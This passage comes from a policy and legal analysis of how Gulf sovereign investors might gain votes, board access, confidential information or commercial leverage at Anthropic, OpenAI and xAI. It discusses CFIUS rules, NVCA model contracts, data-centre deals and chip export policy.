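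A cap on conversion restricts a holder only if the holder can't waive it. Amazon also owns notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all. The terms let it convert only while it holds 12% of Anthropic or less. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon chose not to waive this cap for the listing, so Amazon can apparently waive it. A lab that wanted to restrict a state fund in the same way would have to keep the power to waive the cap for itself.

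### Few people to persuade

Founder control is an effective defence against foreign voting power. If all the other holders of Anthropic's Class A shares, including sovereign funds, voted together against the founders, they would still lose by about 60 to 40. So a government has little reason to build up a block of shares or look for allies among other investors, and the founders have little need to seek its vote.

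Critics can reply that concentrated control leaves an outsider with only a few people to persuade. Four founders control the general vote at Anthropic, and three of the four current trustees would form a majority of the Trust. At SpaceX, an outsider would need to persuade only Musk. Someone who can offer these people what they want for their companies may be able to influence them without owning any shares.

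Anthropic's change of mind about Gulf money lends some support to this reply. When Amodei prepared staff for the change in 2025, Mubadala was the only known Gulf state investor, and its shares reportedly had no vote. Anthropic's leaders let Gulf governments into its funding rounds because they had decided the company needed the capital. The episode shows that a lab can change its policy towards a foreign state without pressure from that state's votes, though it doesn't show that the Gulf gained any say over Anthropic's models.

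Spreading the votes more widely would not obviously help. There would still be only a few managers, and they would still need money. A fund with 3% of the votes could also threaten to support their opponents. Founder control removes that threat, but it also prevents other shareholders from replacing founders who give a foreign government too much.

How much it matters if a state investor persuades a company's leaders depends on who else can stop them. At Anthropic, four founders who had been persuaded could fill three board seats, but directors chosen by the Trust would hold the other four and could dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's Foundation can remove directors who make a bad deal, if its own board is willing to act. SpaceX has no comparable body with power over Musk. HUMAIN's votes there are negligible, but Musk has the final say over partnerships such as HUMAIN's planned data centre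 with xAI.

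## Board seats, observers and access to information

A fund with 1% of the votes can't decide anything at a frontier lab. But if its representative attends board meetings, the fund can hear about plans before the public does and talk to the few people who control the company. A fund with no one at those meetings may still have a contractual right to see budgets and other private documents.

### What directors and observers can do

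Directors vote and receive the papers for every meeting, and Delaware law lets them examine the company's records for purposes related to their role. They also owe the company loyalty, so a director nominated by a state fund would break the law by putting the fund's interests ahead of the company's.

That duty does not always keep information from the fund. A Delaware judge wrote in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) that when a director serves as a shareholder's representative, the shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director. A lab that wanted to keep board papers from a state fund's head office would be wise to include a contract term that bars the director from sharing them.

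An observer normally owes the company only what a contract requires. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the trade body for American venture investors, publishes model contracts for funding rounds, which its *Model Legal Documents* page calls "industry-embraced". Under its *Investors' Rights Agreement* (2025), an observer may attend every board meeting and gets the same notices, minutes and other papers as the directors. The company may exclude the observer from part of a meeting to protect trade secrets, highly confidential information or legal advice, or because of a conflict of interest. How much an observer learns about a lab's technology therefore depends on how strictly the lab applies these exceptions.

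The exceptions make no difference to CFIUS, which can review a foreign stake in a TID business if it comes with a board or observer seat. Directors take part in decisions, while observers can influence them by speaking, and an agency could hardly establish afterwards everything an observer had heard. The rule also covers seats at a parent company. In the regulation's example, reproduced in FindLaw's *Covered investment*, the investor can nominate a director of a company whose subsidiary makes a critical technology. xAI similarly has a parent company, SpaceX.

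According to the model agreement, an observer right is often inconsistent with a passive foreign investment, and a common solution is a side letter stating that the foreign investor gets no observer, whatever the other documents provide. A state fund's side letter may therefore just as well remove rights as grant the hidden privileges that outsiders tend to suspect.

### Who sits on the labs' boards

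No public record shows a sovereign investor nominating a director at any of the three labs. In October 2026, shortly before Anthropic's listing, loops counted six directors and one vacancy on the company's board. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and had not yet replaced Jay Kreps, who resigned in May. Holders of voting preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital, and hers was the only seat a state fund could have helped fill.

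In venture capital, the lead investor in a round often gets a board seat. GIC co-led Anthropic's Series H with five other firms, but none of the six had a representative on the board. Investors are no more likely to get a seat since the listing, because the founders' votes decide three seats and the Long-Term Benefit Trust fills four. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) also classes it as a "controlled company", so Nasdaq's rules don't require a majority of its directors to be independent.

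The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors. None of the directors serving when the company reorganised in October 2025 came from a state fund, but one, Adebayo Ogunlesi, had a business connection to MGX. He runs Global Infrastructure Partners, part of the investment manager BlackRock. The National reported that MGX joined his firm and others that month in a deal worth about $40 billion for Aligned Data Centers. Ogunlesi is not MGX's nominee and owes his loyalty to OpenAI, but MGX can have a working relationship with an OpenAI director without holding a board seat.

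Before the xAI merger, SpaceX's board consisted mainly of Elon Musk, the company's president Gwynne Shotwell and long-standing private investors. It also included Donald Harrison, an executive at Google, a large corporate investor that had invested in SpaceX in 2015. None of the state investors is known to have had a representative on the board.

Observers are harder to rule out. The best-documented observer at an AI lab came from Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest backer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), issued in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, describes how Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee, observed OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024. The order also records Musk's account that Microsoft gave up the position after antitrust regulators began to investigate it.

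When MGX invested in Anthropic in February 2026, EnterpriseAM noted that it was unclear whether MGX's stakes in the labs would bring board seats. MGX has taken a board seat elsewhere. In 2025 it joined the software company Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake in a plan to buy a combined 45% of TikTok's American business, according to Newsio's *The Abu Dhabi investor that's funding AI while trying to save TikTok*. The joint venture, which launched in January 2026, announced that each of the three owned 15% and that David Scott, an MGX executive, was one of its seven directors.

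MGX has a seat on the board of TikTok's American venture, which holds personal data on a large part of the US population, the kind of data that CFIUS rules protect. But a US law had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell or close the American business, President Trump backed the buyers, and the government wanted new owners who would help to run it. MGX also owns 15% of the venture, far more than it owns of any lab. The seat shows that MGX has no general policy of staying off boards. Its apparent absence from the labs' boards probably has more to do with the size of its stakes, the labs' own rules and the prospect of a CFIUS review.

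### Three kinds of information

Investors learn most of what they know about a private company through information rights, which don't require anyone to attend a meeting. A lab's private information falls into three broad groups: accounts and forecasts; strategy, such as which customers the lab is trying to win and when it will release its next model; and technical knowledge, including model weights, training methods and the security measures that protect them.

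| Information | What the NVCA model gives a large investor | When CFIUS can review a stake in a TID business that brings it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and forecasts | Annual and quarterly accounts, the yearly budget and sometimes monthly accounts | Not for this alone |
| Strategy, customers and release plans | Conversations with company officers, and board papers if the investor has an observer | If the investor also has a director, an observer or a part in certain decisions |
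| Technical knowledge | Nothing that the company reasonably considers a trade secret | If the knowledge is needed to make a critical technology, or in any case if the investor has a board role |

The model agreement gives these rights only to a "Major Investor", and each company sets its own threshold for qualifying. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, set its threshold at 224,155 shares and excluded competitors, according to an agreement on CapEdge. A sovereign fund that invested hundreds of millions of dollars in a lab would probably meet most such thresholds.

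A Major Investor receives quarterly accounts within 45 days of the end of each quarter, annual accounts within 180 days of the end of each year, and an annual budget and business plan broken down by month. To monitor the investment, it may also visit the company, examine its books and question its officers. The company can withhold trade secrets or anything else it considers confidential, as long as it does so reasonably and in good faith.

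An optional clause forbids the company to give foreign investors material nonpublic technical information, because access to it can trigger a CFIUS review. Since it may be unclear what counts as such information, the drafters suggest that some companies limit a foreign investor to financial information. Another optional clause keeps foreign investors from getting a board role or more than 10% of the votes, "unless otherwise approved by the Board of Directors". A lab that badly needed a state fund's money could therefore have its board approve an exception, although the rights it then granted might bring the stake under CFIUS review.

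Financial information can also reveal strategy. Suppose a state fund receives monthly budgets from Alder, the hypothetical lab, showing that spending on compute will triple in March and fall back in August, and that the marketing budget will double in October. An analyst who knew the industry could infer that Alder was planning a large training run and an autumn release, and might estimate the size of the new model. Because the budgets contain only financial information, receiving them would not bring the fund's stake under review.

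The rules may also fail to cover some information about security. In one of the regulation's examples, which FindLaw reproduces, a foreign company buys 4% of a business and gets to see the source code of a system that controls an oil pipeline. That counts as technical access, as would a description of the system's security weaknesses. For a critical technology, however, information counts only if it is needed to make the technology. Knowing how a lab guards its model weights would help a thief, but nobody needs that knowledge to build a model. A briefing on the lab's security might therefore not count as technical access, unless the data centre itself counted as critical infrastructure.

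#### Passing information on

The model agreement allows an investor to use confidential information only to monitor its investment or make decisions about it. But the investor may share the information with its own shareholders, partners and affiliates in the ordinary course of business, if it tells them to keep the information confidential. An affiliate is any company under common control with the investor.

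Private venture funds are routinely allowed to share a company's information with their shareholders and affiliates, but a state fund's shareholder is a government, and its affiliates may include most of a country's large companies. If a lab signed the standard text with PIF, the fund could send the lab's budget to Saudi officials who oversee the fund's investments, and possibly to HUMAIN. The fund would break the agreement only if the recipients used the budget for something other than overseeing the investment, such as planning HUMAIN's own models, and the lab would have trouble finding out. A careful lab would replace the clause with a list of named people who may receive its information.

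### The purchase of Twitter

The best-known dispute over state investors' information rights concerned Twitter, which Musk bought for $44 billion in October 2022 and renamed X. QIA contributed $375 million. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal and his company Kingdom Holding kept about 35 million Twitter shares, worth $1.9 billion at the purchase price, instead of selling them to Musk. PIF had bought almost 17% of Kingdom Holding earlier that year, so the Saudi state also held an indirect stake.

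The Washington Post reported that investors who had put in at least $250 million would get access to confidential company information. QIA and Kingdom Holding were both above that amount. Press accounts did not make clear whether the access covered only business information or something more sensitive, such as data on Twitter's users.

Senator Chris Murphy asked CFIUS to examine the Saudi stake, and according to the Post, Treasury officials asked Twitter about its agreements with foreign investors. President Biden said in November 2022 that Musk's relationships with other countries were "worthy of being looked at". Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, who chaired CFIUS, first said she saw no basis for a review, but later that month she said she had misspoken and that it would be appropriate to look at any national security risks. CFIUS never announced a review or an outcome.

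A review might have run into a gap in the rules. Musk, an American citizen, controlled Twitter, so the foreign investors' stakes gave them no control. Access to personal data does not by itself make a stake a covered investment, so a right to read confidential reports about Twitter's users would not have been enough, though an observer seat would have been.

The Saudi government had by then obtained data on Twitter's users through employees instead. In August 2022 a jury convicted a former employee, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors said that he and a colleague had accepted money and gifts to look up the accounts of the government's critics. Prince Alwaleed had owned Twitter shares since 2011, but the scheme needed no shareholder right. Judging a lab's exposure to a foreign state by its investor contracts alone would miss this kind of access.

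In March 2025 xAI bought X and paid with its own shares, so the remaining investors in the Twitter purchase became xAI shareholders and later SpaceX shareholders. It is not publicly known whether their information rights survived xAI's purchase of X.

### Investors with stakes in several rivals

MGX owns parts of all three labs, and QIA has invested in both Anthropic and xAI. A fund that received private information from two competitors could pass one company's plans to the other. Owning both discourages this somewhat, because a leak that helped Anthropic at OpenAI's expense would benefit one of MGX's holdings and hurt another. A leak to a company outside the three labs would be more tempting. G42, which co-founded MGX and shares its chairman, has developed its own language models, and HUMAIN is building models while its parent company looks for foreign technology.

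Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a professor who has reviewed foreign investments for the State Department, told ProPublica that the US government's key question about SpaceX's investors would be whether they had obtained non-public information about the company's technology or strategies. Her concern was that an investor with interests in competitors could pass the information to them. The covered-investment rules address only part of this concern, because they treat access to technology as a trigger but not access to strategy.

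Under the NVCA's standard model contract, the company accepts that an investment fund may see many companies' plans and invest in direct competitors, provided the fund keeps each company's information confidential. Competitors can lose their information rights, but a financial investor doesn't count as a competitor if it and its affiliates own less than 20% of any rival and can't appoint a director there.

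On those terms, MGX's stakes of a few percent in each lab would not make it a competitor of the others. But MGX would lose the exemption if it and companies under common control with it owned 20% or more of G42, and the contract defined G42 as a rival. HUMAIN would probably count as a competitor of xAI from the start because it develops models itself, and so would PIF, as HUMAIN's main owner. Large investors often negotiate an exemption by name.

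#### OpenAI's terms

The Financial Times and others reported that OpenAI had asked investors in its October 2024 funding round not to back its competitors. Musk and xAI sued, arguing that this was an illegal boycott. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied the reports in a sworn declaration, according to Foretek's *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'* (2025).

According to Altman, OpenAI told investors who were due to get continuing access to its confidential information that it would end that access if they made "non-passive investments" in competitors. He said this was necessary to prevent misuse of sensitive information, and that he understood it to be standard in the industry. He also said OpenAI told no investor that they had to stay away from rivals to buy its shares.

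In March 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to order OpenAI to stop making the alleged demand to investors. The judge gave the newspaper articles little weight and noted that xAI had not produced a statement from any investor who had received it. xAI had also raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's investors. The judge did not decide what OpenAI had told its investors, so Altman's declaration remains the best public evidence of the terms.

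MGX first invested in OpenAI in that same October 2024 round. By October 2025 it had also invested in xAI and Anthropic, according to PitchBook data cited by Newsio. Under Altman's rule, MGX could keep any access it had to OpenAI's confidential information if it held only shares in xAI and Anthropic, with no board role. If it took an observer seat at Anthropic, that investment would presumably no longer be passive, and OpenAI would end the access.

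It's less clear whether OpenAI's rule would apply if Anthropic only sent MGX its budgets. Altman did not define a non-passive investment, and many investors would call a stake with ordinary information rights passive. By that definition, MGX could have received forecasts from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the same time without breaking the rule.

OpenAI let MGX co-lead its March 2026 round despite the fund's other stakes. Perhaps OpenAI considered those stakes passive, or MGX had never been among the investors with continuing access to its information. OpenAI may also have wanted MGX's money more than it wanted to apply its own terms strictly. The rule still gives a fund with good access to OpenAI a reason to refuse a larger role at a competitor.

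The Clayton Act, an antitrust law, sets a firmer limit by forbidding the same person to serve as a director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size. US agencies argue that a firm can also break this rule by sending different people to the two boards, so MGX would risk a legal challenge if it put its own executives on the boards of both OpenAI and Anthropic. In Musk's lawsuit, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission argued that companies should not be able to avoid the rule by appointing observers instead of directors. The court did not decide the question because Microsoft's observer had already left OpenAI's board.

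### The legal right to inspect records

Shareholders in a Delaware company can demand to see certain records even if their contract gives them no information rights. Section 220 of the state's corporation law gives this right to holders of any number of shares, voting or non-voting, so it covers every sovereign investor that directly owns shares in Anthropic or OpenAI. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has a similar law for shareholders who have held their shares for six months or own at least 5%.

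Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. Before then, courts sometimes ordered companies to hand over emails and other informal records. The law now lists what a shareholder can normally get, including the charter, three years of annual financial statements, minutes of board meetings, and papers the board received in connection with its decisions. A court can order more only in limited cases, such as when a company has kept no minutes or the shareholder shows a compelling need.

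The shareholder must act in good faith and have a proper purpose connected with its interest as a shareholder. It must describe that purpose and the records it wants in reasonable detail, and the records must relate specifically to the purpose. Investigating possible wrongdoing is a proper purpose if the shareholder has some credible evidence of it, but curiosity about a competitor's technology is not. The company can black out unrelated passages and require the shareholder to keep the records confidential.

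Suppose a state fund had evidence that Alder's managers had hidden a serious security breach from shareholders. It could demand the board's minutes and papers on the breach, some of which might describe the lab's defences. It could not use the law to get model weights or training code, which are not on the list. The fund would also have to state its reasons and might have to defend them in open court, which a government trying to learn secrets would be unlikely to want.

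Many investors in private companies have signed away their legal right to inspect company records. In the NVCA model, each investor waives its rights under Section 220 until the company lists on a stock exchange. If Anthropic's investors signed such a waiver, they regained the right in November 2026.

### What changes when a lab lists

Under the NVCA model, an investor's rights to accounts, budgets, visits and an observer end immediately before the first public offering. The company may stop sending financial information one or two months before it files for the listing. Two of the three labs have gone public. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June listing and Anthropic listed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

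From then on, the company publishes quarterly and annual reports that every shareholder can read at the same time. A state fund that used to receive only yearly accounts may learn more, but one that received monthly budgets will learn less, because a listed company doesn't have to publish its budget and decides how much to forecast.

Regulation FD, a federal rule, also limits private briefings. If a listed company gives material information to a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, the company must also give it to the public. Information is material if it is important to investors, so the rule covers an unannounced model release that would move the share price, but not necessarily a technical detail that would interest only engineers.

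The rule allows a company to brief a shareholder who agrees to keep the information confidential. The shareholder then can't lawfully trade while the information remains private and material. MGX has a large paper gain on Anthropic, and could lose some of it if the price fell while it was barred from selling. Most financial investors avoid such briefings for this reason, but a state that cared more about technology than profit might accept the restriction.

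Business partners can still receive information that other shareholders don't. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contract. Google must know those targets to apply them, although its Class N shares give it no more right to information than any other holder. A sovereign investor that partners with a lab on a data centre could similarly learn about the lab's plans.

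OpenAI has not gone public, so its private agreements with investors may still be in force. If MGX ever had information rights at all three labs, its rights at OpenAI are probably the only ones left. MGX would still have the information it got from the other two, and confidentiality duties can outlast the right to new information. But private forecasts lose most of their value within a year or two.

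## Influence through future money, data centres and market access

A Gulf government with no vote, observer or information rights at a lab still decides whether to join the lab's next funding round. It may also control land and electricity that the lab wants for a data centre, and it can choose the lab's model or a rival's for its ministries. A typical share contract doesn't limit what the government can ask for in return.

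### How to judge an investor's leverage

An investor's leverage depends on how much the lab would lose if the investor walked away, after counting the money, electricity or customers the lab could find elsewhere, so the size of the offer is a poor measure of leverage.

Suppose Alder, the hypothetical lab worth $100 billion, wants to raise $10 billion. A state fund offers the whole amount at that valuation, while private investors would invest only at a valuation of $90 billion. Alder's existing owners would give up 9.1% of the company if it took the state fund's money, compared with 10% if it took the private money. The difference is worth about $1 billion, so Alder should refuse any request from the fund that would cost it more than that. The fund would have far more leverage with the same offer if nobody else would invest and Alder would have to cancel its next model without the money.

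The investor must also be willing to walk away. A fund that turns down a good investment gives up the profit, and a government that stops a half-built data centre loses what it has spent. But a fund may not need to make a threat. Company managers who hope for its money next year may avoid decisions they expect its government to dislike, and outsiders would see no demand or concession.

### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

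Dario Amodei described this problem in a July 2025 Slack memo to Anthropic's staff about seeking investment from the UAE and Qatar. WIRED obtained the memo. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, Amodei acknowledged that taking the money would "enrich dictators" and said he was "not thrilled about it". But he wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

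He argued for taking the money on competitive grounds. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He would have preferred that no lab compete for Gulf favour, but rivals were already doing so. He saw no inconsistency in a company arguing for a rule that binds everyone and then, if the rule fails, reluctantly doing what its competitors do.

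Amodei still opposed building large data centres in the Gulf, but he distinguished this from taking investment. He feared that authoritarian governments with part of the AI supply chain on their territory could use it for military dominance or as leverage over democracies. A purely financial investment would give those governments profits but no chips or models.

That distinction works well for physical control, since a shareholder can't seize a server in Texas, but less well for bargaining. Amodei admitted that the implicit promise of money in later rounds could give Gulf investors some soft power and make their other requests a bit harder to resist. He also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to some of those requests. He proposed taking the money available without such conditions, which he thought would still be many billions, and holding firm if investors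 asked for more.

Anthropic has since taken money from QIA and MGX, and it is not among the announced partners in the two large Gulf data-centre projects that involve OpenAI and xAI. That fits Amodei's plan, but outsiders don't know what the investors asked for, so they can't tell whether Anthropic refused requests or received none.

Gulf investors probably had the most leverage over Anthropic around the time of the memo, but even then the company had other sources of funding. According to press reports that July, it was seeking up to $5 billion. Its September round raised more than twice that, and QIA was one of many investors.

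By November 2026, Anthropic needed foreign state investors much less. It raised at least $107 billion that month from its listing and the accompanying private share sale. If a Gulf fund had withdrawn a $10 billion offer and nobody had replaced it, Anthropic would have lost less than a tenth of the total. MGX bought shares in the listing at the same price as everyone else. As a listed company, Anthropic can also raise money from thousands of investors who have no chance to negotiate side agreements.

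A long fall in share prices could restore some of the funds' leverage. Anthropic would still have to pay for its compute commitments, and selling shares becomes expensive when the market is weak. State funds can keep investing through a downturn, when other investors may want to hold on to their cash.

### OpenAI's search for money in autumn 2026

OpenAI had no lead investor and fewer alternatives when it sought up to $30 billion that autumn, and it cut its asking valuation from about $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. If both figures exclude the new money, $30 billion would buy 2.3% of the company instead of 2.1%, and the cut would cost existing owners about $3 billion. The concession is real, but any investor with that much money to offer might have won it.

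On 2 November 2026, Sam Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, and OpenAI signed four agreements there. Funds in the region were reportedly still discussing the funding round at the time, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes three of the agreements in some detail. In one, the government uses OpenAI's models to check permit and certificate applications against its rules, starting with food imports. Officials still make the final decisions.

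Under another agreement, Mubadala and Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will use OpenAI's models to look for investments and assess their risks. Inception42 also signed a five-year deal to bring the models to government, businesses and schools in the UAE. Mubadala, a founding partner of MGX, is therefore an OpenAI customer, while MGX is a shareholder and possible source of new money.

The timing suggests that Abu Dhabi and OpenAI may have considered the investment and the contracts together, but neither Lee nor Stanciuc reports that one depended on the other. The contracts mostly benefit OpenAI by bringing it paying customers. They could become a source of pressure later if OpenAI comes to rely on the revenue and the government threatens not to renew them.

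### HUMAIN, Grok and the Saudi data centre

HUMAIN's investment in xAI is the most openly commercial of the sovereign stakes. In November, HUMAIN (2025) announced a framework agreement with xAI to develop data centres in Saudi Arabia, including one of more than 500 megawatts that would be xAI's first large-scale compute site outside the United States. Musk said the first phase would have a capacity of only 50 megawatts, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500- MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). The companies also agreed to deploy Grok across the country, in government and business.

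HUMAIN bought its $3 billion of xAI shares three months later. Its press release, reproduced in Wamda's *HUMAIN takes significant minority stake in xAI through $3 billion Series E* (2026), says the investment "builds on" the data-centre partnership. In September 2026, HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told Semafor, "We don't do passive investments, that will never happen" (Martin, 2026, *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*). He said HUMAIN would back companies that commit to using Saudi data centres for some of their computing or to bringing staff to the country.

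Amin was describing plans for a new venture fund, seven months after the xAI purchase, so his statement doesn't prove that HUMAIN attached the same condition to its xAI shares. xAI also signed the data-centre agreement before it received the money. Still, the deals with xAI follow the pattern Amin described, and his statement would make it harder for a lawyer to show that HUMAIN's purpose was solely passive investment.

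The $3 billion itself probably gave HUMAIN little leverage. It was 15% of xAI's $20 billion Series E, which had an original target of $15 billion. Even if no other investor had replaced HUMAIN, xAI would still have raised $17 billion.

HUMAIN's $3 billion investment looks even smaller next to xAI's resources after the merger. SpaceX spent $7.72 billion on AI infrastructure in the first quarter of 2026, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. At that rate, $3 billion would have lasted about five weeks. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, Anthropic also pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent compute, which adds up to $3 billion in under two and a half months.

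The data centre may be harder to replace than the money. Morningstar reports that SpaceX built its first two Colossus II clusters for $2.7 million per megawatt. At that rate, a 500-megawatt site would cost about $1.35 billion, presumably without the chips. SpaceX could easily afford that, but electricity and permits are harder to get quickly. Amin says HUMAIN's data centres are about 30% cheaper for customers than those elsewhere. If xAI came to depend on a full-sized Saudi site, the threat of losing it would matter much more than the threat of losing a shareholder.

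HUMAIN would also lose from a dispute, because it would have an expensive building without its main tenant. According to Martin, PIF has also disclosed a $26 billion stake in SpaceX, far more than HUMAIN's investment can account for. The Gulf has become a less attractive location because the Iran war brought attacks on AI infrastructure in parts of the region. HUMAIN is strengthening the defences around its sites.

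A data centre can also create a security risk. HUMAIN said the site would be used to train models as well as run them. If xAI trains or runs Grok there, the model's weights will be in a building that a Saudi state company helps to operate. This access would come from an infrastructure contract instead of a share purchase, so the CFIUS rules on covered investments might not apply. Protection would then depend on export controls and xAI's own security.

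### Stargate UAE and a government version of ChatGPT

The UAE can offer abundant energy and fast construction, as CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* notes. In May 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The cluster is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus that the UAE and US presidents had unveiled a week earlier, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). In late October 2026, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

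As part of the agreement, the UAE also promised to match every dollar it invests in the Abu Dhabi campus with a dollar for American AI infrastructure, including OpenAI's Stargate data centres, according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025). The UAE therefore hosts and finances OpenAI's infrastructure, in addition to holding shares in the company through MGX.

OpenAI could probably manage without Stargate UAE, the Abu Dhabi site. Altman said in October 2025 that the company had committed to about 30 gigawatts of compute, and the site would be only about 3% of that. Losing the UAE's investment in American data centres might hurt OpenAI more, but how much of that money would go to OpenAI's own sites is not public.

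The UAE is also a small market by OpenAI's standards. Axios reported that the deal would provide ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, to the whole population, though OpenAI's announcement promised only to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". At the usual $20 a month, subscriptions for all of the UAE's roughly 11 million people would bring in about $2.6 billion a year. OpenAI raised almost 50 times that amount in its March 2026 funding round.

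The closest case to a sovereign investor shaping a lab's product is a version of ChatGPT for the UAE government. OpenAI was developing it with G42, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). It was to speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. Altman was trying to raise another $50 billion at the time, and MGX, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs along with G42, co-led OpenAI's round the following month.

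The overlap would make it awkward for OpenAI to refuse G42. But the UAE asked for the product as a customer, and could have done that without owning any shares. Technology companies have long adapted their services to local censorship, including in countries that had no stake in them. Nothing in Albergotti's account suggests that MGX's investment depended on the chatbot, and the details were still under discussion.

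OpenAI defended this kind of adaptation on the day the report appeared, arguing in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that useful AI has to respect local laws and reflect "cultural norms and values". Albergotti reports that OpenAI also planned to tell users of the ordinary ChatGPT when local law restricted an answer.

OpenAI makes a firmer promise in its published rules for its models. In its own products, such as ChatGPT, it commits never to use system messages, the background instructions a model receives before a conversation, to deliberately compromise objectivity. This may not cover the UAE version, because OpenAI adapts models to local markets with additional training rather than system messages, and G42 might run the product rather than OpenAI. A promise that covered every version of the model and every method of changing it would protect better against a government that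 wanted the model to follow its political line.

### Chips and the US government

The Gulf states need American chips for their data centres, and the US government decides whether they can buy them. A sovereign investor might therefore want a lab to support its case in Washington. The lab may do so without any pressure, because it needs the same chips for its own projects in the region.

President Trump gave HUMAIN and G42 more access to advanced chips in May 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That November, in the week HUMAIN announced its xAI agreement, the Commerce Department authorised each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Hancock reported that the first Nvidia shipment for the Abu Dhabi campus arrived in May 2026.

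In July 2026 the Commerce Department went further and let the UAE government and approved companies receive AI chips without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) gave military cooperation as the main reason, including the UAE's support in the war against Iran, and noted that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews, the rule simplified the treatment of some equipment that OpenAI and xAI use in the UAE. Both labs gained from a policy that an investor's government also wanted. That gives them a reason to lobby for it, though it doesn't show that the investor asked them to.

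The matching promise weakens the UAE's position as an investor. If the UAE stopped financing American data centres to put pressure on OpenAI, it would break a commitment to the government that controls its chip supply. MGX has a more limited status under the July rule than G42. The law firm Steptoe notes that the department will look favourably on licence applications for chips and servers involving MGX, but that it did not make the fund an approved entity. The department's return to licence requirements in November 2026 also shows that even a close partner can't count on keeping its access.

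The clearest concessions on record are those Gulf companies made to Washington. HUMAIN and G42 need American suppliers and investors at least as much as the labs need these two companies. Martin reports that HUMAIN agreed not to let Chinese labs train frontier models on its computers, though it may still run Chinese open-source models. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that G42 held preliminary talks with American companies about selling them a majority of itself. G42's licence-free access to chips was due to end in 2027 unless it changed its structure. HUMAIN is also looking for outside capital, because PIF wants its companies to depend less on state money.

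#### The Trump family's crypto business

A foreign investor can also influence a lab through the government that regulates it. Emirati investors have large financial ties to World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that President Trump's family helped to found. In 2025 MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance with the company's stablecoin, USD1, a digital token whose issuer promises to redeem it for one dollar. The issuer invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn World Liberty about $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

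The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million four days before Trump's 2025 inauguration. About $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family entities. After the July 2026 export rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren called the deal corrupt and said Trump had made $263 million in connection with the stake. She and other Senate Democrats asked for hearings on whether the investments had influenced chip exports and arms sales.

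World Liberty said that Trump had no part in the transaction and that it gave nobody access to government decisions. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and Trump said he didn't know about the investment because his family handled the business. CNBC found no evidence in the July rule that the deals had influenced it, and the UAE's role as a military partner is another possible explanation for the policy.

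Even without a bargain over chips, the payments matter for the labs. CFIUS and the Commerce Department both answer to the President, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department briefly forced Anthropic to turn off two of its models. A lab might therefore treat an investor with close ties to the President's family more carefully than its 1% or 2% stake would justify. The concern is reasonable, but no public evidence shows that MGX or Sheikh Tahnoon used those ties to seek anything from a lab.

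### What the cloud companies gained

Amazon, Google and Microsoft show how much a minority investor can gain when it also supplies something a lab needs. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They used documents the FTC had ordered the companies to provide, so the study reveals much more about these private contracts than any available source does about the sovereign stakes.

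The cloud companies had gained large financial interests in the labs, along with rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on their investors' cloud services, so some of the money returned to the investors as revenue, and it became more expensive for the labs to switch suppliers. The partnerships could also give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others didn't have. The staff described possible harm to competition but did not conclude that any company had broken the law.

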